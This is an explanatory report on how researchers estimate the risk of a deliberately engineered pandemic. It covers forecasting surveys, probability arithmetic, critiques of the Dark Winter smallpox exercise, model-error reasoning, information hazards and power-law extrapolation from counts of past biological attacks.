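# Estimating the Risk of a Deliberately Engineered Pandemic: Worst-Case Reasoning, Risk Models and Expert Judgement

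## What is being estimated, and why it cannot be checked directly

An engineered pandemic is one caused by a pathogen that people have built or altered. Nobody is known to have started one on purpose. Governments and funders still have to decide how much to spend on vaccines, laboratory oversight and disease surveillance, so they want to know how likely such an event is. Researchers have published estimates of that probability since at least 2008.

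With no past cases to count, some researchers extrapolate from smaller biological attacks, or multiply together the chances of each step an attacker would have to complete. Others borrow figures from laboratory accidents and natural pandemics, or ask experts. The results differ widely. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on a 2022 forecasting contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its specialists in biological risk gave a median (the middle answer) of 1% for human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100. Its superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, gave 0.01%. These two groups disagreed about the same event, but many other gaps between published figures arise because people were estimating the chances of different events.

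### Routes, pathogens and death thresholds

An outbreak can begin naturally, often when a pathogen spills over from animals (a zoonosis), accidentally, when a pathogen escapes from research, or deliberately, when somebody releases one to do harm. Williams, Lewis and colleagues, in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, use "biosafety" for efforts against accidental exposure and "biosecurity" for efforts against misuse.

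Whether anyone altered the pathogen is a separate question from whether anyone meant to release it. Laboratories can accidentally release an unaltered pathogen, as in 2004, when research on the SARS virus led to the last nine cases of the disease. An enhanced virus, which people have deliberately altered to spread more easily or cause worse disease, can also escape by mistake. The term "engineered pandemic" therefore does not imply that the release was deliberate. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses the term in *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* for both weapons and research pathogens that escape through a failure of laboratory safety.

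A deliberately engineered pandemic requires both an altered pathogen and an intentional release, and few published figures estimate the risk of that combination alone. Several surveys cover any human-caused epidemic, whether accidental or deliberate. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts from an estimate of accidents in research on enhanced pathogens and doubles it to allow for misuse, because an earlier analysis had found the two risks about equally serious. Half of the resulting figure is accident risk, so quoting the whole figure as the risk of an attack overstates that risk twofold.

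Studies also differ in how many people must die before an event counts. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) set the threshold for human-caused epidemics at 100,000 deaths, and their median expert put the risk of one at 0.3% a year. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* repeats the results of an informal survey, taken at a 2008 conference in Oxford, that used a threshold of a billion deaths. The 2022 tournament used several thresholds. One of its questions, listed by Williams and colleagues, was about declared international health emergencies with 10,000 deaths.

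| Threshold | Deaths, at a population of about 8 billion | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths | 10,000 | The tournament's question on declared international health emergencies |
| 100,000 deaths | 100,000 | Williams, Righetti and colleagues; the tournament's questions on biological weapons |
| 1% of humanity within five years | About 80 million | The tournament's main questions on pathogens |
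| 10% of humanity within five years ("catastrophe") | About 800 million | Surveys before and after the tournament |
| 1 billion deaths | 1 billion | The 2008 Oxford survey |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | Nearly everyone | Surveys before and after the tournament |

These thresholds are far apart, since 1% of humanity is 800 times 100,000 people. An outbreak that passes a higher threshold has also passed every lower one, so for the same cause and period, passing the higher threshold cannot be more probable. An estimate for one threshold implies nothing more than this about another. To say how much less probable the higher threshold is, an estimator needs a view of the tail, the rare, extreme end of the range of outcomes. People's views of the tail differ so much that no fixed ratio can convert one kind of estimate into the other. In the 2008 survey, the estimate for an engineered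 pandemic fell by a factor of five between a billion deaths and extinction (10% to 2%). Between catastrophe and extinction, the estimates of the tournament's biorisk experts fell by a factor of three (3% to 1%), and those of its superforecasters fell by a factor of eighty (0.8% to 0.01%).

Comparison tables often set the tournament's extinction figures beside estimates of other outcomes, and the labels can obscure the difference. The philosopher Toby Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics over a century is the risk of "existential catastrophe", which includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. The forecasting site Metaculus asked about a fall in population of more than 95%, which could leave some 400 million people alive.

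Matching estimates can be just as misleading. When the tournament's teams looked for a historical base rate (how often events of a given kind have happened), they most often settled on 0.3% to 0.35% a year for a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity. The low end matches the median expert's estimate for a human-caused epidemic, but the teams were counting past plagues, and the expert's estimate used a death threshold 800 times lower.

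### From one year to many

An annual probability is the chance that an event happens in a given year. To get from there to a longer period, take the chance *p* of an event in one year. The chance of a quiet year is 1−*p*, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1−*p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

1 − (1−*p*)^*n*

A risk of 0.3% a year over 75 years gives a total risk of 1 − 0.997^75, or about 20%. Multiplying 0.3% by 75 gives 22.5%, which is slightly too high because it counts futures with two events twice. The error is small when the risk is small, but at 2% a year multiplication gives an impossible 150% over the same period, while the formula gives 78%.

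A probability over a long period can also be converted into an annual one. The biorisk experts' 3% for a catastrophe between 2022 and 2100 works out at about 0.04% a year, or one in 2,600. This is lower than the 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic, but it refers to an event that kills 800 million people rather than 100,000.

All this assumes that the risk stays the same every year, which few people believe about biotechnology. If the risk changes, each year needs its own *p*, and the chances of getting through each year without an event are multiplied as before. Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year for 25 years and 0.4% a year for the next 50. The total over 75 years is again about 20%, the same as with a steady 0.3%, but the chance of an event in the first 25 years is 2.5% instead of 7%. That difference would matter to a government budgeting for the next decade, and the cumulative figure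 does not show it. Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked only about 2028, so extending their 0.3% over a lifetime requires the added assumption that the risk stays constant.

### Why an empty record settles so little

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster says "30% chance of rain" on a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. There are none for deliberately engineered pandemics, and if the true risk were 0.3% a year, the average wait for the first event would be more than three centuries. Forecasts of human extinction also couldn't be scored if it happened, because nobody would be alive to do so.

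The absence of a deliberately engineered pandemic so far is only weak evidence about the annual risk, even when the estimates being compared differ tenfold. Genetic engineering is roughly fifty years old. If the annual risk had been 0.1% throughout, the chance of fifty years without an event would have been 0.999^50, or 95%; at 1%, it would have been 0.99^50, or 61%. The record therefore favours the lower estimate by about 1.6 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 61% and the higher one 39%. It would take about 330 years without an event to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. If the estimates were 0.1% and 0.3%, fifty years without an event would favour the lower by only 1.1 to 1.

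Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but as Williams notes, they earned it largely on short-run questions, and it remains open whether that skill carries over to questions about 2100. The tournament included a few questions with near dates, such as those on malaria deaths and new mRNA vaccines. Good scores on these would be evidence of sound judgement about public health over a couple of years, but rather weak evidence of sound judgement about extreme outcomes. Williams, Lewis and colleagues call the accuracy of long-run forecasts of rare or unprecedented events "largely unproven". According to the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species*, Ord offers his figures as a guide to the right order of magnitude.

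Statisticians have a standard way to set an upper limit on the probability of an event that has never been observed. Under the "rule of three", if something has not happened in *n* trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. This limit is the probability *p* at which *n* trials without the event would be only 5% likely, so (1−*p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1−*p* is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and medical researchers use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial. If 1,500 patients take a drug without a certain reaction, the true rate is probably below one in 500.

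Fifty event-free years give an upper bound of 3/50, or 6% a year. That is twenty times the expert median of 0.3%, and almost every estimate in the debate falls below it. Lowering the bound to 0.3% would take a thousand event-free years. Because the bound is only a ceiling, it is consistent with an annual risk of one in a million as well as one of 6%.

Even this modest result assumes that an event would have become known and that the trials, here years, are alike. On the first assumption, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that reports zero harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed and for how long. The second is roughly true of patients in a drug trial, but a year in the 1970s, when few laboratories could alter a virus, is poor evidence about a year in the 2020s. The effective record is therefore shorter than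 fifty years, by an amount nobody can state.

The method works well when its assumptions hold and the record is long. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) start with the at least 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived. At a constant extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). A rate above one in 14,000 a year would have given humanity less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, so they conclude that the natural rate is almost certainly lower. They say the argument cannot be extended to hazards that earlier humans never faced, including biological warfare.

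### When an outbreak would not settle the matter either

A single event would be ten times as likely if the annual risk were 1% than if it were 0.1%, which would make it far stronger evidence than the half-century of quiet years before it. But using it as evidence would require agreement about what the event was.

Such agreement is hard to reach. Williams, Lewis and colleagues note that false accusations are easy to make and that those responsible have strong reasons to hide their role. Small laboratory infections may go unnoticed, while large outbreaks attract competing explanations. The well-documented cases therefore tend to be medium-sized, to come from relatively open countries, and to involve pathogens for which natural infection was never a credible explanation. The origin of the 1977 influenza pandemic is still disputed. Its strain had circulated in the 1950s, and the leading hypotheses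 are a laboratory accident and an escape from a vaccine trial.

COVID-19 is the most prominent example. In June 2025, after more than three years of work, a World Health Organization expert panel judged spillover from animals the best supported hypothesis (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2025) and found no scientific evidence for the escape of a deliberately manipulated virus. Yet the organisation's director-general said the same day that all hypotheses must stay under consideration (WHO, 2025). According to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, he said that China had not supplied hundreds of early viral sequences, further details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work at the city's laboratories. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reported that the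 release of the diaries of Anthony Fauci, a former US health official, restarted the argument in July 2026.

For *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024) asked 1,138 experts, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, how likely they thought different origins were, and got usable answers from 168 in 47 countries. To protect respondents from official pressure, they left out countries that Freedom House rates "not free", including China and Russia. On average the experts gave 77% to a natural origin and 21% to a research accident. The median for a natural origin was 90%, because a minority with strong doubts pulled the average down. One expert in five saw at least an even chance that the origin was not natural, and 51% thought that major gaps in knowledge remained. The completion rate was 15%, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.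 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, got a similar estimate from more than 50 superforecasters, who put 74% on a natural origin in *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024).

The tournament's organisers chose to score forecasts of laboratory escapes by counting fractions of events. If a panel of experts gives a 30% chance that an outbreak came from a laboratory, it counts as 0.3 of an event. This is sensible, but it measures forecasts against opinion, and the result depends on how one combines the experts' answers. COVID-19 would count as 0.21 of a research accident using the mean answer in Ackerman and colleagues' survey, but could count as no more than 0.1 using the median.

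This uncertainty also affects forecasts of the next pandemic. In the same survey, 42% of experts said that proof of a research accident behind COVID-19 would raise their estimate of the chance that the next pandemic will start that way. Their current estimates therefore depend partly on a question that may never be answered.

A deliberate release would probably be harder to confirm than an accident, because the attacker might want it to look like a natural outbreak. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues for a standing international mechanism to establish the facts about outbreaks whose origin is unclear.

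Forecasters have run into this problem in practice. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform, asked whether human bioengineering would cause "a biological event of high consequence" in people, animals or plants before 1 January 2030. In late 2025, its *Forecasted Questions* page showed a crowd forecast of 7%. One participant published objections to the rules for deciding the outcome. The forecaster wrote that it could take months or years to determine where a pathogen had come from, unless someone confessed or credible evidence of a specific incident emerged. The rules also treated an official health emergency and a pandemic as the same thing, though an emergency is much easier to declare, and for plants the announcement of a new disease outbreak seemed to be enough. They excluded anything that already existed in its current form outside a laboratory, without making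 clear how small an alteration would count.

The same person thought deliberate use of a pandemic pathogen was the least likely scenario and expected most of the danger to come from accidents. On that view, very little of the crowd's 7% concerns an attack. RAND has since closed the platform, at least three years before the question was due to end, and kept it as a read-only archive.

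## What worst-case scenarios show and what they leave out

Planners can imagine an attack and work through it even when there are no past attacks to count. A worst-case scenario describes a severe event in detail, usually with a timeline and case numbers, so that responders can find out how they would cope. Some governments plan for a less extreme version, the "reasonable worst case", which must be plausible as well as severe.

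A scenario can show that an outcome is possible if it is consistent with what scientists know about disease. If real officials act it out, it can also show where they would run out of vaccine, staff or legal authority. It cannot show how likely an attack is, because it assumes that one happens. Early advocates of biodefence were open about this. Lakoff recounts in *Unprepared* that experts at a US government meeting in 1999 chose their top priority by how badly a disease would hurt an unprotected population, not by the chance of an attack. Donald Henderson, who had directed the eradication of smallpox, thought an attack unlikely but potentially catastrophic.

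### How Dark Winter reached a million deaths

Four American organisations ran the best-known exercise, Dark Winter, in June 2001. Former senior officials played the members of the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. They met three times over two days to respond to two simulated weeks of a smallpox epidemic started by a covert attack. The designers modelled the epidemic on natural outbreaks, so in this report's terms it was deliberate but not engineered.

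In the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* exercise (2001), the players had heard of 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths by the last meeting. A slide in the script projected 3 million cases and a million deaths about six weeks later, with a note that the numbers were "highly speculative".

*Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (Barrett, 2006) sets out the assumptions behind those totals. The designers assumed 3,000 first infections, ten new infections from every case, death in 30% of cases, and a national stock of 12 million vaccine doses. Three rounds of spread turn 3,000 infections into 30,000, then 300,000, then 3 million. At a 30% death rate, 3 million infections lead to 900,000 deaths, roughly the million on the slide. According to Lakoff, the design left the players no decision that would have averted disaster.

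The rate of ten matters most. The designers examined 34 European outbreaks from 1958 to 1973, and Lakoff reports that they took the rate from Yugoslavia's 1972 outbreak because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, put the historical average at three and objected that such inflated rates assure a disaster whatever the players do. He found signs of the same practice in government exercises on another disease, with rates of five or ten where the historical average was one.

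Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues (2006), in *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, reviewed records of 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. Each first case infected a median of two people, and about half of the outbreaks ended with three cases or fewer. The range was 0 to 38, though, so the designers' figure of ten is not absurd. It is close to the median of twelve for outbreaks that spread mainly inside hospitals, but the median for those in the wider community was one. In effect, the designers applied a rate typical of the first round of spread in a hospital to a whole country over successive rounds.

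Because the calculation multiplies by this rate three times, small changes in it make an enormous difference to the death toll:

| New infections from each case | Cases in the fourth generation, from 3,000 first infections | Deaths among them, at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Dark Winter) | 3,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 3 (historical average) | 81,000 | 24,300 |
| 2 (median of the 51 outbreaks) | 24,000 | 7,200 |
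| 1 | 3,000 | 900 |

Critics also attacked the assumption that the response would barely slow the spread. J. Michael Lane, a former director of the US smallpox eradication programme, told Scientific American for *Uncertain Threat* that it was "totally unrealistic" to suppose that nobody would effectively isolate the sick. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) modelled quarantine and vaccination in an outbreak that began with 100 infections and three new infections per case. It estimated about 4,200 cases over a year. Scaling that up to 3,000 initial infections gives roughly 126,000 cases if the response could keep pace, which is terrible but far fewer than 3 million.

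The organisers' own account, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, describes the inputs as fictional. It also gives two reasons for a high rate: European patients had the potential to infect ten to twenty others, and the disease has never struck a population as dense, mobile and unvaccinated as today's. The second reason is fair, because most people in the countries that Bhatnagar and colleagues studied had received at least a childhood vaccination. Their median of two may therefore be too low for a modern outbreak.

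Several of the exercise's findings would hold even at a lower transmission rate. The players argued over whether the president could take control of the National Guard from the states, and nobody had a quick way to collect medical information from across the country. Vaccine would also have run out. Meltzer and colleagues found that health authorities had historically used a median of 2,155 doses per case to stop an outbreak. At that ratio, 12 million doses would cover about 5,600 cases, fewer than the 6,000 there would have been if each of the 3,000 first patients had infected just one other person. Yugoslavia held its epidemic to 174 infections, but it used a quarantine and had enough vaccine for 20 million people.

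Barrett complains instead that the players were never told about Kosovo, which had 5% of Yugoslavia's population but 71% of its cases. Kosovo had fewer and poorer clinics than the rest of the country, and up to 30% of its people were unvaccinated. Officials who knew this might have asked which American communities were in a similar position, a useful question whatever the probability of an attack.

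Modellers and health officials who met after the attacks of 2001 concluded that outbreak models could not give accurate numbers in this field, but could be used to compare strategies and expose hidden assumptions (McKenzie, 2004, *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools*). Three teams using different methods later agreed, in general terms, that prompt tracing and containment should work. Planners can rely on that sort of result much more safely than on a projected death toll.

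### Why detail persuades

Dark Winter made a strong impression in Washington. The players watched simulated news reports with pictures of dying patients, and the organisers afterwards briefed Vice President Dick Cheney and members of Congress. Lakoff quotes a committee chairman who said that the video made him feel he had "been in the middle of a movie". According to the foreword to Leitenberg's monograph, the federal government committed almost $30 billion to biodefence within four years with virtually no analysis of the threat. The hijackings of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed probably did more than any exercise to bring about that spending, but the scenario gave officials an idea of what to fear.

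Detail makes a story easier to picture, and people tend to think a story is likely if they can picture it. This leads to a mistake psychologists call the conjunction effect, in which people judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of the events on its own. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break in relations after an invasion cannot be more likely than a break in relations for any reason.

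Each uncertain detail added to a scenario makes it less probable, even when it makes the story more convincing. Suppose a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Adding a sixth detail that is 90% likely if the first five happen lowers the probability to about 15%.

An objection to one scenario counts against that scenario, but it does not show that the overall risk is small. If there were ten mutually exclusive routes to the same outcome, each with a 2% chance, the outcome would have a 20% chance even though each route was improbable.

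Availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, adds to the effect, because an exercise gives its players a vivid memory of an event that never took place. Barrett describes how vivid events distorted Americans' sense of risk in late 2001. Air travel fell by 18%, and an estimated 353 more people than usual died on the roads, compared with the 266 passengers and crew who died on the hijacked planes. Flu vaccination among older people did not rise significantly, although flu was a greater danger to them than anthrax. Barrett blames the label "terrorism" for these distortions, but availability would also explain them. Availability can make people complacent too, because an event with no examples is hard to picture. Lakoff notes that before Dark Winter many security officials doubted the threat partly because no mass biological attack had ever occurred.

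Scenario writers may also give an imagined pathogen the worst known value of every trait. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* points out that no existing disease combines the extremes of spread, lethality, resistance to treatment and global reach, though each extreme occurs in some disease. If one pathogen in ten reached the extreme on each of four traits, and the traits were independent, one in 10,000 would reach all four. In nature the combination may be rarer still, because there is often an evolutionary trade-off between lethality and spread. The paper warns that biotechnology might allow people to combine such traits deliberately, in which case frequencies in nature would be a poor guide. But the claim that somebody could build such a pathogen needs its own evidence, which a list of the worst diseases in history does not provide.

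Scenario writers can also make worst-case assumptions about people, pairing a highly capable attacker with a slow government and a frightened public. In *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation criticized official assessments for concentrating on vulnerabilities and worst cases while giving little weight to what was known about real adversaries. It argued that such assessments might help to plan a response but did not show how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other threats.

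### When the reassuring figure may be wrong

A sceptic might answer a frightening scenario with a very low probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a figure at face value. An expert who calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance has really calculated its chance on the assumption that the calculation is right. Let X be the catastrophe, let A mean that the argument for a low risk is sound, and let ¬A mean that it is not. Then:

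P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

The first product is the risk if the argument is sound, weighted by the chance that it is. The second does the same for a flawed argument. Suppose the risk is 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) if the argument is sound, the chance of a serious error is 1%, and the risk is 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) if there is such an error:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁶

The result is one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

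An error rate of 1% is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. The example closest to a catastrophe estimate is a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, which used an argument of around 30 steps to put the chance of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, far higher than the estimate itself.

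That analysis had a gap, which two other researchers found after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year. An error in a reassuring argument therefore shows that the argument did not justify such a low probability, not that the danger was real. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, speaking about a later collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human reasoning is reliable enough to support a figure that low.

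Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, an error could just as well have made the estimate too high as too low. But an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. The same is not true of the median expert's estimate of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. If 0.3% replaces 10⁻⁹ in the formula and the other numbers stay the same, the total falls slightly, to 0.297%. Their argument therefore matters for human extinction, where some of the models in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* give annual risks below one in a million, but it adds nothing to the case for worrying about smaller epidemics. It also counts against near-certain predictions of disaster, because those probabilities can fall more than they can rise.

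A more damaging objection is that the 10⁻⁴ is itself a guess. With a 1% chance of error, the answer is roughly one hundredth of whatever number goes in. A guess of 10⁻² gives a total of about 10⁻⁴, and a guess of 10⁻⁶ gives about 10⁻⁸. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this number should be, so they ask instead how low it would have to be for a risk to be acceptable. In their illustration, a collider threatens 6.5 billion lives and society will tolerate 1,000 expected deaths (probability multiplied by deaths). If the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. This approach requires those offering reassurance to give a reason for believing that it is, but it doesn't produce an estimate of the risk.

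One objection to this form of argument is that it could support any fear. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. They reply that, with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) addresses a related objection, "Pascal's mugging", in which a large enough imagined harm outweighs any improbability, and answers that the objection has no force where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. The pencil reply does not apply to a deliberately engineered pandemic, because infectious diseases spread by a known mechanism and states have used disease as a weapon. But this only shows that the probability is worth estimating, and the formula is uninformative if someone enters 10⁻² because the subject is frightening.

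Adding independent arguments helps more than refining the guess. If two arguments for a low risk each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The guessed risk of 10⁻⁴ if both are flawed then adds only 10⁻⁸ to the total. But arguments about biological attacks are seldom this independent, because most rely on the same few cases of attackers who failed.

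### A record of failure and a changing technology

Specialists draw opposite conclusions from that list. Franz and Alexanian interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts for 80,000 Hours and published their answers anonymously. One expert complained that colleagues in public health and synthetic biology rely too much on precedent, and compared them to people before 1945 who judged what a bomb could do from conventional explosives. Another objected that states have struggled to develop biological weapons, that terrorists have been very unsuccessful with them, and that people cannot learn the necessary skills in graduate school. Such skills involve tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and cannot easily write down.

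The historical evidence supports the sceptics. Leitenberg examined the two most serious known attempts by terrorist groups, by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s and by al-Qaida in the years up to 2001, and neither came close to a working weapon. The anthrax letters of 2001 did kill people, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* (2010) argues that the material seems to have come from a US biodefence laboratory with resources far beyond any terrorist group's. If so, the letters show what a trained insider could do but are little guide to what outsiders could do. *Biological Threats* was a reply to a national commission that thought a bioterrorist attack on a world-changing scale was highly likely within four years, but no such attack happened.

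Those who are more alarmed can accept all of this, and part of the disagreement is about when the threat will arrive. Gerald Epstein told Congress in 2005 that the terrorists of the time mattered less than the trend, because defences take years to build and the spread of biotechnology would "inevitably" bring weapons within reach. Leitenberg replied that "inevitably" is longer than "several" years. Two decades without a catastrophe have supported Leitenberg on the timing, but they don't refute Epstein, who gave no date.

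Whether past failures are a good guide to future risk depends on why the attackers failed. Better technology should make failure less common if they lacked information or equipment, but cheaper tools will help less if they were poorly organised or lacked skill that only comes with practice. One of Franz and Alexanian's alarmed experts suspects that former weapons scientists exaggerated how special their skills were, and that this biased an influential book about them. The analogy with the atomic bomb doesn't clearly favour either side. The bomb overturned every precedent, but it took a vast state programme to build, and sceptics say terrorists lack organisation on that scale.

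Judgements about technology also go out of date. One sceptic in the interviews dismissed the idea that ChatGPT would create a generation of weapon-makers, arguing that learning the steps is a small part of a process that takes years. The sceptic was judging much weaker AI systems than today's. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, cites recent work in which scientists used AI to produce novel viruses as a reason to build defences now. Estimating an annual probability from a record of failure also requires a judgement about how much has changed since, and estimating one from a laboratory advance also requires a judgement about how many people could and would misuse it.

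### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Outsiders can check only part of this dispute because some of the details may be information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone to cause harm if it spread. Researchers who find a weakness in the world's defences may reasonably withhold the details, since publication cannot be undone and one malicious reader may be enough. Even vague warnings can carry some risk. Leitenberg thought that the inflated predictions of the 1990s had aroused interest in biological weapons among "the wrong audiences".

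When a method is withheld, readers have to take the conclusion on trust. Critics could dispute Dark Winter's death toll because its designers had published the transmission rate of ten, and anyone could replace it with three. McKenzie argues for the same openness in outbreak modelling, where publishing assumptions lets others rerun a model with different ones and guards against what he calls "garbage in, gospel out". If the evidence that an attack has become easy is a method the researchers will not describe, outsiders cannot test the claim in this way.

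Both camps draw on evidence that is not public. The expert who told Franz and Alexanian that the barriers are low said that much of the relevant material is classified. The expert who thinks the barriers are high said that the process of making a weapon is not necessarily in the open literature. A third called it "crazy" to let concern about information hazards override everything else, since defenders who refuse to study a threat lose the ability to understand it, and a large public literature already exists.

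Authors can partly address the problem of secrecy by publishing the structure of an estimate, its numerical inputs and the effect of changing each one, while withholding the technical reasons behind a particular input. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team try to judge the risk objectively while another plays devil's advocate and tries to demonstrate a danger, with the two teams repeatedly criticising each other's work. People with security clearances could do this in private. If nobody independent has checked the withheld part, then P(¬A) in the formula for model error, the chance that the argument is flawed, remains higher than it would be after open review. This applies as much to secret grounds for alarm as to secret grounds for reassurance.

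## Counting past attacks and extrapolating to larger ones

Small biological attacks have happened often enough to count. If large attacks are related to small ones in some regular way, that count is a starting point for estimating how often a catastrophic one should occur. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie tried this in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), using arithmetic simple enough for readers to repeat and see which inputs most affect the result.

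### What the counts contain

For non-state attackers, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used two lists from a 2015 assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. One covers 24 biocrimes (attacks with private motives such as murder or extortion) from 1990 to 2015, and the other covers 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014. Each works out at about one a year. Other estimates of the frequency range from 0.35 to 3.5 a year.

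Many of the entries are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. The 42 bioterrorism incidents killed five people, all in the anthrax letters of 2001, and the 24 biocrimes killed one. The lists also leave out attacks that nobody recognised, such as a poisoning that doctors took for a natural illness. Including hoaxes makes attacks look more common than they are and missing unrecognised cases makes them look rarer, but nobody can say which error is larger.

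The count for states has 18 cases of "use (or possible use)" in the 85 years from 1915 to 2000, including outbreaks that historians connect with biological warfare but cannot firmly attribute to it. That is about 0.2 cases a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cut this to 10% a year, because many of the cases happened during wars between great powers and most came before the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. The adjustment is reasonable, but its size is a judgement. Their list of state programmes also gives some reason for caution about relying on the treaty, because the Soviet programme ran until 1992, and Iraq and South Africa started theirs after 1972. The list would also omit any programme that stayed secret.

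State attacks have been far deadlier than the others. Records of Japan's attacks on Chinese towns show an average of 330 casualties each, and one attack set off a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. The authors add two outbreaks whose unnatural origin is suspected but unconfirmed, one with at least 66 deaths and the other with more than 17,000 cases. (Cases are not deaths, so the second figure overstates the toll if it stands beside the 30,000.)

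From all this they roughly estimate one attack a year that kills up to ten people, one a decade that kills 100 to 1,000, and one a century that kills 10,000 to 100,000. In this estimate, attacks become ten times rarer with each hundredfold rise in deaths.

### Extending the line

That pattern is a power law, a distribution in which each tenfold rise in size cuts the frequency by a constant factor. If the smallest attack kills one person, the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is

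P(X ≥ *x*) = *x*^(−α)

The exponent α sets how quickly attacks become rarer as the number of deaths increases. With α = 0.5, a tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about three times rarer (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2). This factor is the same from ten deaths to a hundred as from ten million to a hundred million.

Deaths in terrorist attacks follow a power law, as city populations do, so extremely large events are part of the same pattern as small ones. Most familiar quantities, such as height, do not follow a power law. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) shows what would happen if they did. If Americans' heights followed a power law with roughly the same average as now, 10,000 people would be as tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

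Millett and Snyder-Beattie took 0.5 from earlier work on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons. They asked how likely an attack was to kill more than five billion people:

(5 billion)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

They assumed one attack a year, and guessed that one in ten attacks on that scale would eventually cause extinction through the breakdown of society or other after-effects. Multiplying the 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ chance that an attack reaches that scale by these two figures gives an extinction risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or about one in 700,000.

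A parallel calculation for war uses 97 wars between 1820 and 1997 and a power-law exponent of 0.41. On those figures, about one war in 10,000 would kill more than five billion people. If a new war starts every two years, with a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths and a 10% chance that extinction follows, the risk of extinction from biological warfare is 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. This calculation also assumes that the smallest war kills one person. Lists of wars normally leave out small conflicts, and with a cut-off of 1,000 deaths, the share of wars that kill more than five billion people would be 17 times higher.

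The exponent, α, affects the result more than any other input. Using an α of 0.4 instead of 0.5 makes the five-billion attack nine times as likely, and using 0.6 makes it one-ninth as likely. The published range for the number of attacks, 0.35 to 3.5 a year, only moves the result from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

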